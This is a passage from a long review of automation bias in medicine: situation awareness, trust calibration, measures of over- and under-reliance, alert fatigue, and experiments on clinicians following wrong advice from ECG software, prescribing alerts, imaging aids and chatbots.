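Endsley named the broader pattern the automation conundrum in a 2017 review, and summarised it in a press release, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016). As engineers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over. She predicted that this would "undermine performance and safety in many applications" as long as the automation still needed human oversight.

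When clinicians get worse at catching a machine's failures, patients don't always suffer more harm, because a more reliable machine fails less often. In an invented example, a system fails 100 times a year and staff catch 80 of the failures, so 20 reach patients. An improved version fails ten times, and the staff, now less aware, catch only four, so six reach patients. But if staff had caught 95 of the original 100, only five would have reached patients, and the improved version would have made the hospital slightly less safe. An upgrade is most likely to increase harm where clinicians had been catching most failures, so a hospital needs to know how well they did this before it can judge one.

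### What is the machine doing?

A clinician supervising a machine has to keep track of the machine as well as the patient. Many machines have several modes, and what a button does or a number means depends on the mode. Mode confusion occurs when the operator doesn't know what the machine is doing or why, often because she thinks it is in a different mode.

In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the crash as a possible mode error. The crew apparently meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where that entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as steep.

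The Septra overdose began in much the same way, when an ordering screen applied the right number to the wrong unit. Both machines followed their settings, and the number looked right in both cases.

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that flight computers sometimes surprised even experienced airline pilots, partly because the computers could change mode without a direct command, for example on reaching a set altitude, and gave little sign that they had. More modes made the systems more flexible but gave pilots more to learn and keep track of.

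In 1992, Richard Cook, Woods and Michael Howie described a related failure in an operating theatre. During a heart operation, an anaesthetist used an electronic controller to start an infusion of nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure quickly. An alarm sounded because no drug was flowing. The anaesthetist found a closed valve in the line and opened it, but someone had assembled the equipment in a way that let the drug run in freely. The alarm sounded again. By then the patient's blood pressure was falling, so the anaesthetist decided the drug was no longer needed and switched the controller off.

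Switching off the controller cut its power but did not stop the flow of nitroprusside. The patient's blood pressure fell dangerously low. When the team searched for a cause, they saw that the controller was off and ruled out the nitroprusside. Other drugs brought the pressure back up, and the team later found the nitroprusside bag empty.

This was more a faulty assembly than a strict mode error, but the gap in knowledge was the same. The team noticed the falling pressure promptly but misunderstood it because they were wrong about the machine. "Off" referred only to the electronics, and they needed to know about the drug. Watching the patient more closely would not have corrected their misunderstanding.

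Clinicians can make similar errors with AI tools. A doctor may assume that an AI adviser has the whole record when it has received only the latest notes, and so be reassured when it doesn't mention an old allergy. If she supervises several agents at once, she has to keep track of what each is doing.

### Do doctors remember less when AI writes the note?

Ambient AI scribes record a consultation and draft the note. AHRQ warns that clinicians who use them may recall fewer details about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves. This is not a measured result. AHRQ bases it on the generation effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they produce it than when they read it.

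The generation effect is well established. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed in 1978 that people remembered words better after producing them from a clue than after reading them, and many later experiments replicated the result. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT reported in a 2025 preprint that most people who wrote an essay with ChatGPT could not correctly quote from it shortly afterwards, while most of those who wrote unaided could. The study was small, and remembering the wording of an essay is different from remembering a patient.

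The effect may not carry over in full. A doctor with a scribe still asks the questions, examines the patient and decides on the treatment, so she produces much of the important information herself. She may even remember more, because she can listen instead of typing. But a doctor may work out how the findings fit together while writing the note, and then the loss would be in comprehension, as it was for the people Endsley and Kiris tested. Researchers could test this by having doctors see some patients with a scribe and some without, then asking about those patients at the end of the clinic, before the doctors open the notes.

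What a doctor forgets matters for safety because she checks the draft against her memory. If the draft leaves out the chest pain that a patient mentioned on the way out, nothing on the screen will remind her of it. She may notice the omission if she reads the draft straight after the visit, but is less likely to at seven in the evening, after 20 more patients.

### Whose awareness?

John Flach warned in 1995 that blaming an operator's error on lost situation awareness is circular when the error is the only evidence of the loss. Dekker and Hollnagel raise a similar objection to complacency as an explanation.

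Endsley replies that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. If SAGAT scores taken before a failure predict who will cope with it, the explanation isn't circular, because the scores could have failed to predict anything. Her experiment with Kiris meets this standard reasonably well, but the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and her colleagues meets it only in part. They counted direct tests as evidence about awareness, but also omission and commission errors, reasoning that people who made them must have been unaware. To the extent that it relies on those errors, their figure of −0.29 for awareness is circular. Their figure for performance after a breakdown does not have this problem.

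Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues raised a different objection in 2006, arguing that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and tools and shouldn't be sought in one person's head. With the man with the leaking bowel, the nurse might know that he has just vomited, the chart might hold yesterday's blood pressure, and the surgeon might remember that the join was difficult to make. Nobody needs to know everything, as long as each fact reaches the person who needs it in time.

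In a 2015 reply to her critics, Endsley denied that her three levels were a fixed sequence, since people often use their understanding to decide what to look at next. She had also argued from early on that each member of a team needs awareness suited to her own role, and that members need to share awareness where their roles overlap. She did not accept that a tool can be aware of anything. A chart may contain yesterday's blood pressure, but the number helps the patient only when someone reads it and understands what it means.

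The two views lead to different investigations after an accident. An investigator following Endsley would ask what the UCSF nurse perceived and understood when she scanned the first tablet. One following Stanton and Salmon would also ask why the pharmacist, who knew the intended dose, and the nurse, who could see the number of tablets, never had occasion to compare what they knew.

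## When does a clinician trust a machine the right amount?

The UCSF nurse trusted the barcode scanner for a job it did not do, but trusting it less for everything would also have been a mistake. Trust calibration, or how well a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do, therefore involves more than the person's overall level of trust.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

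The standard account, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual’s goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows. A doctor trusts an AI's dose suggestion if she expects it to be right, and relies on it when she signs the order.

Trust and reliance can differ. A doctor with 40 results to sign may rely on software she distrusts because she has no time to do the work herself. Another may trust a dosing calculator but do the sum in her head because that is quicker. Lee and See named time pressure, workload and self-confidence among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. A staff survey about trust in AI is therefore a poor guide to how staff use it. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*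 (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), a study of 223 dermatologists, found that reported trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards an AI's advice.

Lee and See described three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. A doctor who has used a sepsis score on adult wards for two years might trust it because it has usually been right, because she knows it uses pulse and white cell count, or because its designers intended it for patients like hers. If she moves to a maternity ward, the score's good record may mislead her, since labour itself raises both measurements. Knowing the score's process or purpose would alert her to the problem. The UCSF nurse also seems to have trusted the scanner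 for its past performance, without considering its process.

Hospitals can't solve the problem by hiring sceptics. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust when a machine's ability changes, but said this needed further study.

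### Right on average, wrong about the patient

Lee and See used three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is whether trust matches the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor if a large drop in capability causes only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function of the machine (functional specificity) and a particular moment (temporal specificity), or to the machine as a whole over the long run.

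In an invented example, an AI tool suggests antibiotic doses for 100 patients. It is right for 76 of the 80 patients with healthy kidneys but only 10 of the 20 with failing kidneys, or 86 in all. A doctor who believes the tool is right 86% of the time is calibrated on average. But if she applies that figure to every patient, she trusts the tool too little for patients with healthy kidneys, where it is right 95% of the time, and far too much for those with failing kidneys, where it is right only 50% of the time.

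Suppose she also rejects 14 correct doses for patients with healthy kidneys because they differ from the doses she is used to. She has now accepted 86% of the suggestions from a tool that is right 86% of the time. This would look ideal in an audit, even though she has accepted all 14 wrong doses.

She could have done better because the errors had a pattern and kidney function was on the chart. Some errors have no pattern that a person could detect. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that if all errors are like this, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person and never follow it if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when something about the case distinguishes good advice from bad.

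### Measuring appropriate reliance

The simplest way to score a clinician's decisions is to sort them by whether the AI was right and whether she accepted its answer.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

A clinician's over-reliance rate is the share of the tool's wrong answers that she accepts, and her under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that she rejects. The doctor with the antibiotic tool accepted all 14 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 100%, and rejected 14 of the 86 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 16%.

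A weakness of this table is that a clinician may agree with the AI without having relied on it. If a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and the AI then gives the same wrong answer, the table counts over-reliance, although she would have made the mistake anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer once alone and again after seeing the advice, and count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed in correctness. They calculate two ratios:

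relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Küper and colleagues applied both to their dermatologists in a 2023 online study. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. The researchers made the AI wrong in five of the 24 cases and told participants it was 80% accurate. The counts below come from the study's 5,352 pairs of answers.

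| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |

The dermatologists switched to correct advice that contradicted them in only 139 of 1,384 cases (RAIR 10.0%), and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 (RSR 85.6%). In the simpler table, the AI was wrong 1,115 times and the final answer was also wrong in 625 of those cases, an over-reliance rate of 56%. But in 543 of the 625, the dermatologist had been wrong before seeing any advice. The same doctors can look gullible or stubborn depending on the measure, so an over-reliance rate means little without its definition.

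An RSR of 85.6% is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because it came mostly from the dermatologists rarely changing their minds. They abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in 14.4% of cases and corrected a wrong answer after right advice in 10.0%. Someone who changed her mind equally often whether the advice was right or wrong would have an RAIR and an RSR that added up to 100%, and the dermatologists' figures add up to 95.6%.

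The scoring slightly underrated the dermatologists, because Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong. A doctor who moved from a confident wrong answer to the middle got no credit, while one who moved there from a right answer counted as misled. Measured by distance along the scale, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. They still missed a large opportunity to improve. When only the dermatologist or the AI was right, it was the AI 71% of the time, yet the dermatologists' accuracy rose by only one percentage point. They might have behaved differently with real patients and real consequences.

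Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment has a similar problem. They asked 199 lay people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations from the AI, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers took the RSR to mean that people could recognise wrong advice, but the same people kept their own answer almost as often (70.4%) when the AI was right and they were wrong. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR changed little, which is modest evidence that the highlighting helped people tell right advice from wrong.

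These ratios also rely on hindsight. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time, while people working alone were right about 55% of the time. Following the AI in every disagreement would have lowered their scores, yet each rejection of correct advice counted as under-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people's results with the best anyone could achieve by combining their own first judgement with the AI's advice. It separates how often people follow the AI from how well they tell good advice from bad. This is fairer and helps in choosing a remedy. A doctor who follows the AI too rarely may need to see its track record, while one who can't tell when it is wrong needs better information about each case.

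RAIR and RSR exclude cases in which the clinician and the AI agree. This is reasonable because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance when the advice matches the clinician's first answer. But it means the measures miss the danger of both being wrong together. The dermatologist and the AI were both wrong in 546 cases, and the final answer was right in only three of them. On a ward, such agreement might reassure a doctor who would otherwise have asked a colleague.

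Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the simple table's approach, ten used the ratios from Schemmer and colleagues, and two classified all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, so most of this research does not show how trained clinicians behave.

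### When is a check worth doing?

Telling good advice from bad usually takes a check, and nobody can check everything. A check is worth doing when

p × d × H > C,

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, H is the harm avoided by finding it, and C is the cost of the check. To compare harm with cost, both can be in minutes of staff time, with H as the time a clinic would be willing to spend to prevent the harm. The figures that follow are invented.

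An AI system prepares a refill of a blood-pressure tablet that a patient has taken for years. If one such refill in 200 is wrong, checking the record catches half the errors, and the clinic would spend two hours to prevent the usual consequences of an error, then the check is worth 0.005 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds. That is enough time to glance at the drug and dose, but not to review the chart for five minutes.

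The system also calculates chemotherapy doses, and makes one error in 1,000. A pharmacist who recalculates the dose from the patient's height and weight finds 90% of these errors. If the hospital would spend 500 hours (30,000 minutes) of staff time to prevent one overdose, each check is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × 30,000 = 27 minutes. That is 90 times as much checking as a refill warrants, even though the AI is five times as reliable with chemotherapy doses.

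The risk of a task depends more on the drug than on what the task is called. Methotrexate for arthritis is usually a weekly tablet, and taking it daily can kill, so a methotrexate refill belongs in the same risk category as chemotherapy.

The value of d is easy to overlook, but a check with a d of zero is worthless however high the stakes. The barcode scan at UCSF had a d of zero for errors in the order itself.

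People already weigh effort against stakes to some extent. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely on AI less when the stakes are high, as with an email to their boss, than when they are low, as with judging the mood of a tweet. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites reviews that link over-reliance to the demands of verification. This fits the rule, since a higher C makes fewer checks worthwhile. But the clinician bears C, in time she is already short of, while the patient bears most of H.

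Checking also shows what p is, a benefit the rule leaves out. A clinic that never checked its refills would not find out if a software update doubled the error rate. It therefore makes sense to check a small random sample in detail, even when no single check would pass the test.

### Acting on an alarm and resting on its silence

Alarms present clinicians with a different choice because they are silent most of the time. Alarm researchers distinguish compliance from reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than Lee and See's. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance on silence leads to omission errors.

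Joachim Meyer argued in 2004 that compliance should depend on how many alarms are true, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent. The two can differ greatly for one device. Only one in 54 warnings from the invented alert in the first section was real, so a doctor had little reason to comply without checking. But when the alert stayed silent, only about one order in 19,000 was dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 overall. She would be right to doubt its warnings but take some comfort from its silence, at least for the kinds of danger it was built to detect.

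In practice, compliance and reliance affect each other. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are more harmful than misses. In the version they published in 2007, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. Another experiment found that each type of error mainly affected one response but also had some effect on the other. If false alarms do reduce both, an oversensitive alert does a less obvious harm, because staff also lose the time they could have saved by relying on its silence.

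*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most safety-related workplaces set alarm thresholds very low, accepting false alarms to miss as few critical events as possible.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is mainly a decline in compliance. Its most obvious sign is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, gives a median of 87% for drug-interaction alerts and a range of 49% to 96%. Heleen van der Sijs and her colleagues published the same range for drug safety alerts in 2006. In January 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* still described override rates above 90%, so there is little sign of improvement in 20 years.

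*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns that a high override rate does not by itself prove fatigue or unsafe care. The overridden alert may duplicate another, concern a known exception, or be broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a broken alert that was meant for hospital admissions but also fired when an outpatient doctor opened the record. The 2025 review mentions a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission and later judged 92% of them insignificant. Staff were right to override those, so to measure the danger, a hospital has to find out how many of the important 8% they also dismissed.

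The effect of false alarms on responses to later alarms is harder to establish, and the best clinical evidence comes from video. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed nurses at a children's hospital. For each alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room, they timed the response and counted the alarms in the previous two hours that had needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when there had been more of these needless alarms.

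This fits the "cry wolf" explanation but doesn't prove it. A nurse who has just seen a wriggling child repeatedly set off the monitor has good reason to finish another task first. Most of the later alarms were probably false too, so the delay may have harmed few children, but it is dangerous because a true alarm can sound the same.

In the group's next study, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in 551 hours of video needed action, or one in 235, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. When nurses respond that slowly, the monitor does little to protect a patient who suddenly collapses, though the nurses may have good reasons for most of the delays.

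Staff also describe responding less urgently after unnecessary calls. In *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System*, a junior doctor recalled climbing several flights of stairs to emergency calls where nobody needed him, and deciding not to rush to the next. Evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions simulator studies in which drivers' compliance with warnings was similar despite different false-alarm rates.

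The worst combination is probably low compliance with high reliance. An intensive care nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when his blood pressure suddenly fell. Someone had silenced the alarm, so nobody detected the fall in time, and the patient recovered less well than staff had hoped. By contrast, a participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them, and so felt no fatigue. Those alerts were useless, but at least staff didn't assume a patient was safe when no alert appeared.

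### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. They let some people watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked everyone to bet on either the model or a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. People seemed to forgive a human error more easily than a similar one by a machine.

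Later work complicated the finding. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave it less weight, which made them less accurate. The dermatologists resemble those forecasters, and the more experienced ones relied on the AI less. But this may reflect people's tendency to prefer their own opinion to anyone's advice, rather than aversion to algorithms. Küper and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because they had no comparison group that received the same advice from a colleague. An experiment with chest X-rays did vary the source, and Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that wrong advice misled physicians whether it came from an AI or a radiologist.

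If aversion begins with visible mistakes, trust will depend on how noticeable an AI's errors are, as well as how common or harmful they are. A note that records a man's sex as female is easy to correct but may make a doctor distrust the whole system, while a plausible but wrong dose won't reduce her trust if no one notices it.

### Fluent answers as a poor guide

Language models make many plausible errors. When a junior doctor guesses, she often hesitates or uses vaguer words, and her supervisor learns to listen for this. A language model predicts which words are likely to come next, and it can state a wrong dose in the same confident, grammatical prose as a right one. In Lee and See's terms, a reader who judges accuracy by the writing will have trust with poor resolution, because the writing changes little when accuracy drops.

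The probabilities a model assigns to its answers may be a better guide to its accuracy than its prose. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy before the training that turned it into an assistant, and matched it less closely afterwards. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025, using models that developers have since replaced, that people overestimated how accurate the models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants were not clinicians judging cases in their own field, who might do better.

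Patients seem to have the same difficulty. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (Shao, Scheideman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which patients could not reliably tell AI answers from physicians' answers and rated low-accuracy AI advice about as highly as doctors' advice, or higher. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some trainee general practitioners in Germany named fluent, plausible answers as a source of bias, and three admitted they had nearly let one sway them.

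Designers have tried to give clinicians a better cue by displaying the AI's uncertainty, but Raees and Papangelis list this among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. A link to the guideline behind a recommended dose may be more useful, because it makes checking easier and more likely to reveal an error. The doctor still has to open the link, since the German trainees had also come across references that the model had made up.

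## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from a machine?

Published estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong advice from a machine range from about 6% to 90%, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In Küper's study, dermatologists who had the right answer and then received wrong advice gave up their answer 14.4% of the time, but these cases made up only 1.5% of all their answers. A rate calculated over all cases also falls when the AI makes fewer mistakes, even if clinicians get no better at rejecting them.

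The lowest figures come from an early systematic review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011). Goddard and colleagues proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician who was right at first switches to the machine's wrong answer. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the rate ranged from 6% to 11% in the medical studies reviewed. Goddard and colleagues also wrote that most research showed better performance with clinical decision support, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

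A negative consultation can be counted only if the clinician reaches an answer before seeing the advice. Many clinical systems display their advice first, so the count misses clinicians who follow wrong advice but would have been right without it. To include them, researchers have to compare clinicians who get wrong advice with clinicians who get none. Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of this kind and found that wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, clinicians who would make 40 mistakes in 100 hard cases on their own would make about 50 with wrong advice.

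### Misread heart tracings

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) offer some of the best evidence from real clinics, because most modern ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis with the tracing. One common suggestion is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding, so a false diagnosis can harm patients.

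In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) collected six months of ECGs from all 31 primary care centres in one Swedish region. The software had diagnosed atrial fibrillation, or the related rhythm atrial flutter, in 988 patients. Experts reread the tracings and found that 89 of these diagnoses (9%) were wrong. The primary care doctor's own interpretation was on record for 77 of the 89, and in 36 of those 77 cases (47%) the doctor had accepted the mistake. Twelve patients started anticoagulants without needing them.

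Hospital doctors have done better. Lindow and his co-authors describe a 2004 study by Frank Bogun and colleagues, in which the ordering physicians left 24% of such mistakes uncorrected, and a more recent study in which doctors left 15% uncorrected. Lindow and his co-authors say that misdiagnosis changed the management of 42% of patients in Bogun's study, while Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, report unnecessary treatment in 10%. The two figures agree if the 42% refers only to patients whose diagnosis nobody corrected, since 42% of 24% is about 10%.

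Clinic records can't separate doctors who followed the computer from doctors who would have made the same mistake alone. A randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, which the Swedish paper summarises, came closer by having internal medicine residents read some ECGs with the computer's interpretation and others without it. On ECGs that the computer had misread, residents were right 57% of the time without its interpretation and 48% with it. They were wrong about half the time when they saw bad advice, but most of those errors would have happened anyway, as the ECGs that computers misread may well be hard for doctors too.

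In an older study by Hillson and colleagues that used simulated cases, only 24% of primary care physicians corrected one wrong computer ECG reading and only 10% corrected another. The 90% figure is the share who did not correct the second reading, so it is based on a single ECG.

### Alerts that warn about the wrong drug

Prescribing software can mislead in both of the ways Mosier and Skitka described, by missing a dangerous drug or by warning about a safe one. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), asking 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of requested drugs included one that was clearly dangerous for them. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

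Every student worked through three scenarios without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with faulty ones. The faulty software missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the built-in drug reference.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
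| Missed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

In the first row, students missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios with faulty software, but they also missed it in 49.1% with no software, so the software's failure to warn accounts for only about 29 percentage points. False warnings account for a much larger share of the cases where students withheld the safe drug, because students seldom withheld it without one.

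Opening the drug reference does not seem to have been enough to prevent errors. In a third of the scenarios, the researchers interrupted students with a dose calculation that appeared only while they were viewing drug information. When the alerts were faulty, it appeared for 116 of the 120 students, so nearly all of them had opened the reference at least once. Of those 116, 79% still missed the dangerous drug and 59% withheld the safe one. Some may have looked up a different drug, and others may have had the right page open without taking it in, like the people Parasuraman and Manzey described.

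### Misleading advice on scans

Clinicians reading images usually have no reference to consult, so they have to weigh the advice against their own reading. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

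Among the radiologists, 28% got both misleading cases wrong and another 28% resisted the bad advice both times. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% resisted both times. If everyone else made one mistake, the radiologists were wrong in about half of the misleading cases and the other physicians in about 62%.

Labelling the advice as AI-written made no detectable difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as often. This weakens the case for calling the effect automation bias, because people seem to have been responding to advice in general. Machines may still cause more errors in practice. Gaube and her co-authors noted that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, whereas software can present its advice first and on every case.

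Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported larger effects in 2023. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested ratings came from the researchers, but the radiologists thought they came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

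| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the AI's suggestions were right, and the difference between them appeared only when the suggestions were wrong. A department that audited its readers while the AI was working well could easily conclude that its juniors were as good as its seniors.

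Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice, and neither measured how participants performed without advice. The gap between the two columns therefore combines the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice.

### Good advice against bad

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a trial involving 457 American hospital clinicians and case descriptions drawn from the records and X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were in each patient, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI's predictions. For some patients, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, which might, for instance, predict pneumonia because a patient was old.

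On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an X-ray with the areas that influenced the prediction highlighted. The highlighting should have revealed when the biased model relied on something irrelevant. With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference between 9.1 and 11.3 could be due to chance.

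An experiment with a no-advice condition makes it possible to estimate how often a system can be wrong before it does more harm than good. If right advice raises accuracy by g points and wrong advice lowers it by h, a system that is wrong in a share q of cases helps overall as long as

q < g ÷ (g + h).

For Jabbour's clinicians who saw no explanations, the limit is 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. The table gives the limit for each experiment. For Jabbour's trial, "right advice" means advice from the ordinary model, which also made some mistakes, and "wrong advice" means advice from the biased model.

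| What the experiment measured | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Limit for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai: ECGs read correctly | 53% or 57% | 68% | 48% | 63% |
| Lyell and colleagues: dangerous drugs caught | 51% | 92% | 22% | 59% |
| Jabbour: diagnoses right, without explanations | 73% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Jabbour: diagnoses right, with explanations | 73% | 77% | 64% | 33% |

(Tsai's residents scored 53% alone on the ECGs that the computer read correctly and 57% on those it misread.)

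The limits vary mainly because good advice helped some groups more than others. Prescribing alerts caught dangers that half the students would have missed, so students could receive many faulty alerts and still do better with alerts than without them. Jabbour's clinicians gained little from the ordinary model and had more to lose from bad advice. The prescribing limit also falls to about 33% if withholding a safe drug counts as much as giving a dangerous one.

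These limits are rough because they are based on the assumptions that all mistakes are equally serious and that people would follow the advice just as often if its error rate changed. But they help in judging the more alarming results. The Swedish ECG software was wrong in 9% of its diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter, far below the limit from Tsai's trial, so doctors who sometimes followed its mistakes may still have read ECGs better with its help than without it.

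### Does training protect doctors from a language model's mistakes?

Most of these experiments used alerts, labels or percentages. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested written advice from a chatbot instead. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources.

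For three of the six patients, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations shown to half of the physicians. The other half saw the recommendations unaltered. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

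Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, the average scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

The trial randomized which physicians saw the flawed advice, and all of them had the same patients and the same kind of training, so it is good evidence that the planted errors lowered the scores. It can't show how far the flawed advice pushed physicians below their unaided level, because they all had access to AI advice.

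A hypothetical doctor scores 75% alone and 85% with sound advice. In a trial with errors planted in the advice for three of six patients, she spots every error and assesses those three patients herself. She averages 85% on the patients with sound advice and 75% on the others, or 80% overall. That is five points below an equally skilled colleague who had sound advice throughout, although the doctor never followed wrong advice.

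The actual gap was more than twice that size, which suggests that the errors misled physicians. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered patients, those given flawed advice must have averaged about 62% on the other three. Physicians who would have scored higher than that without the tool were worse off using it, but nobody measured how many would have. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included physicians who used only conventional resources, and a third group like that would have shown this here.

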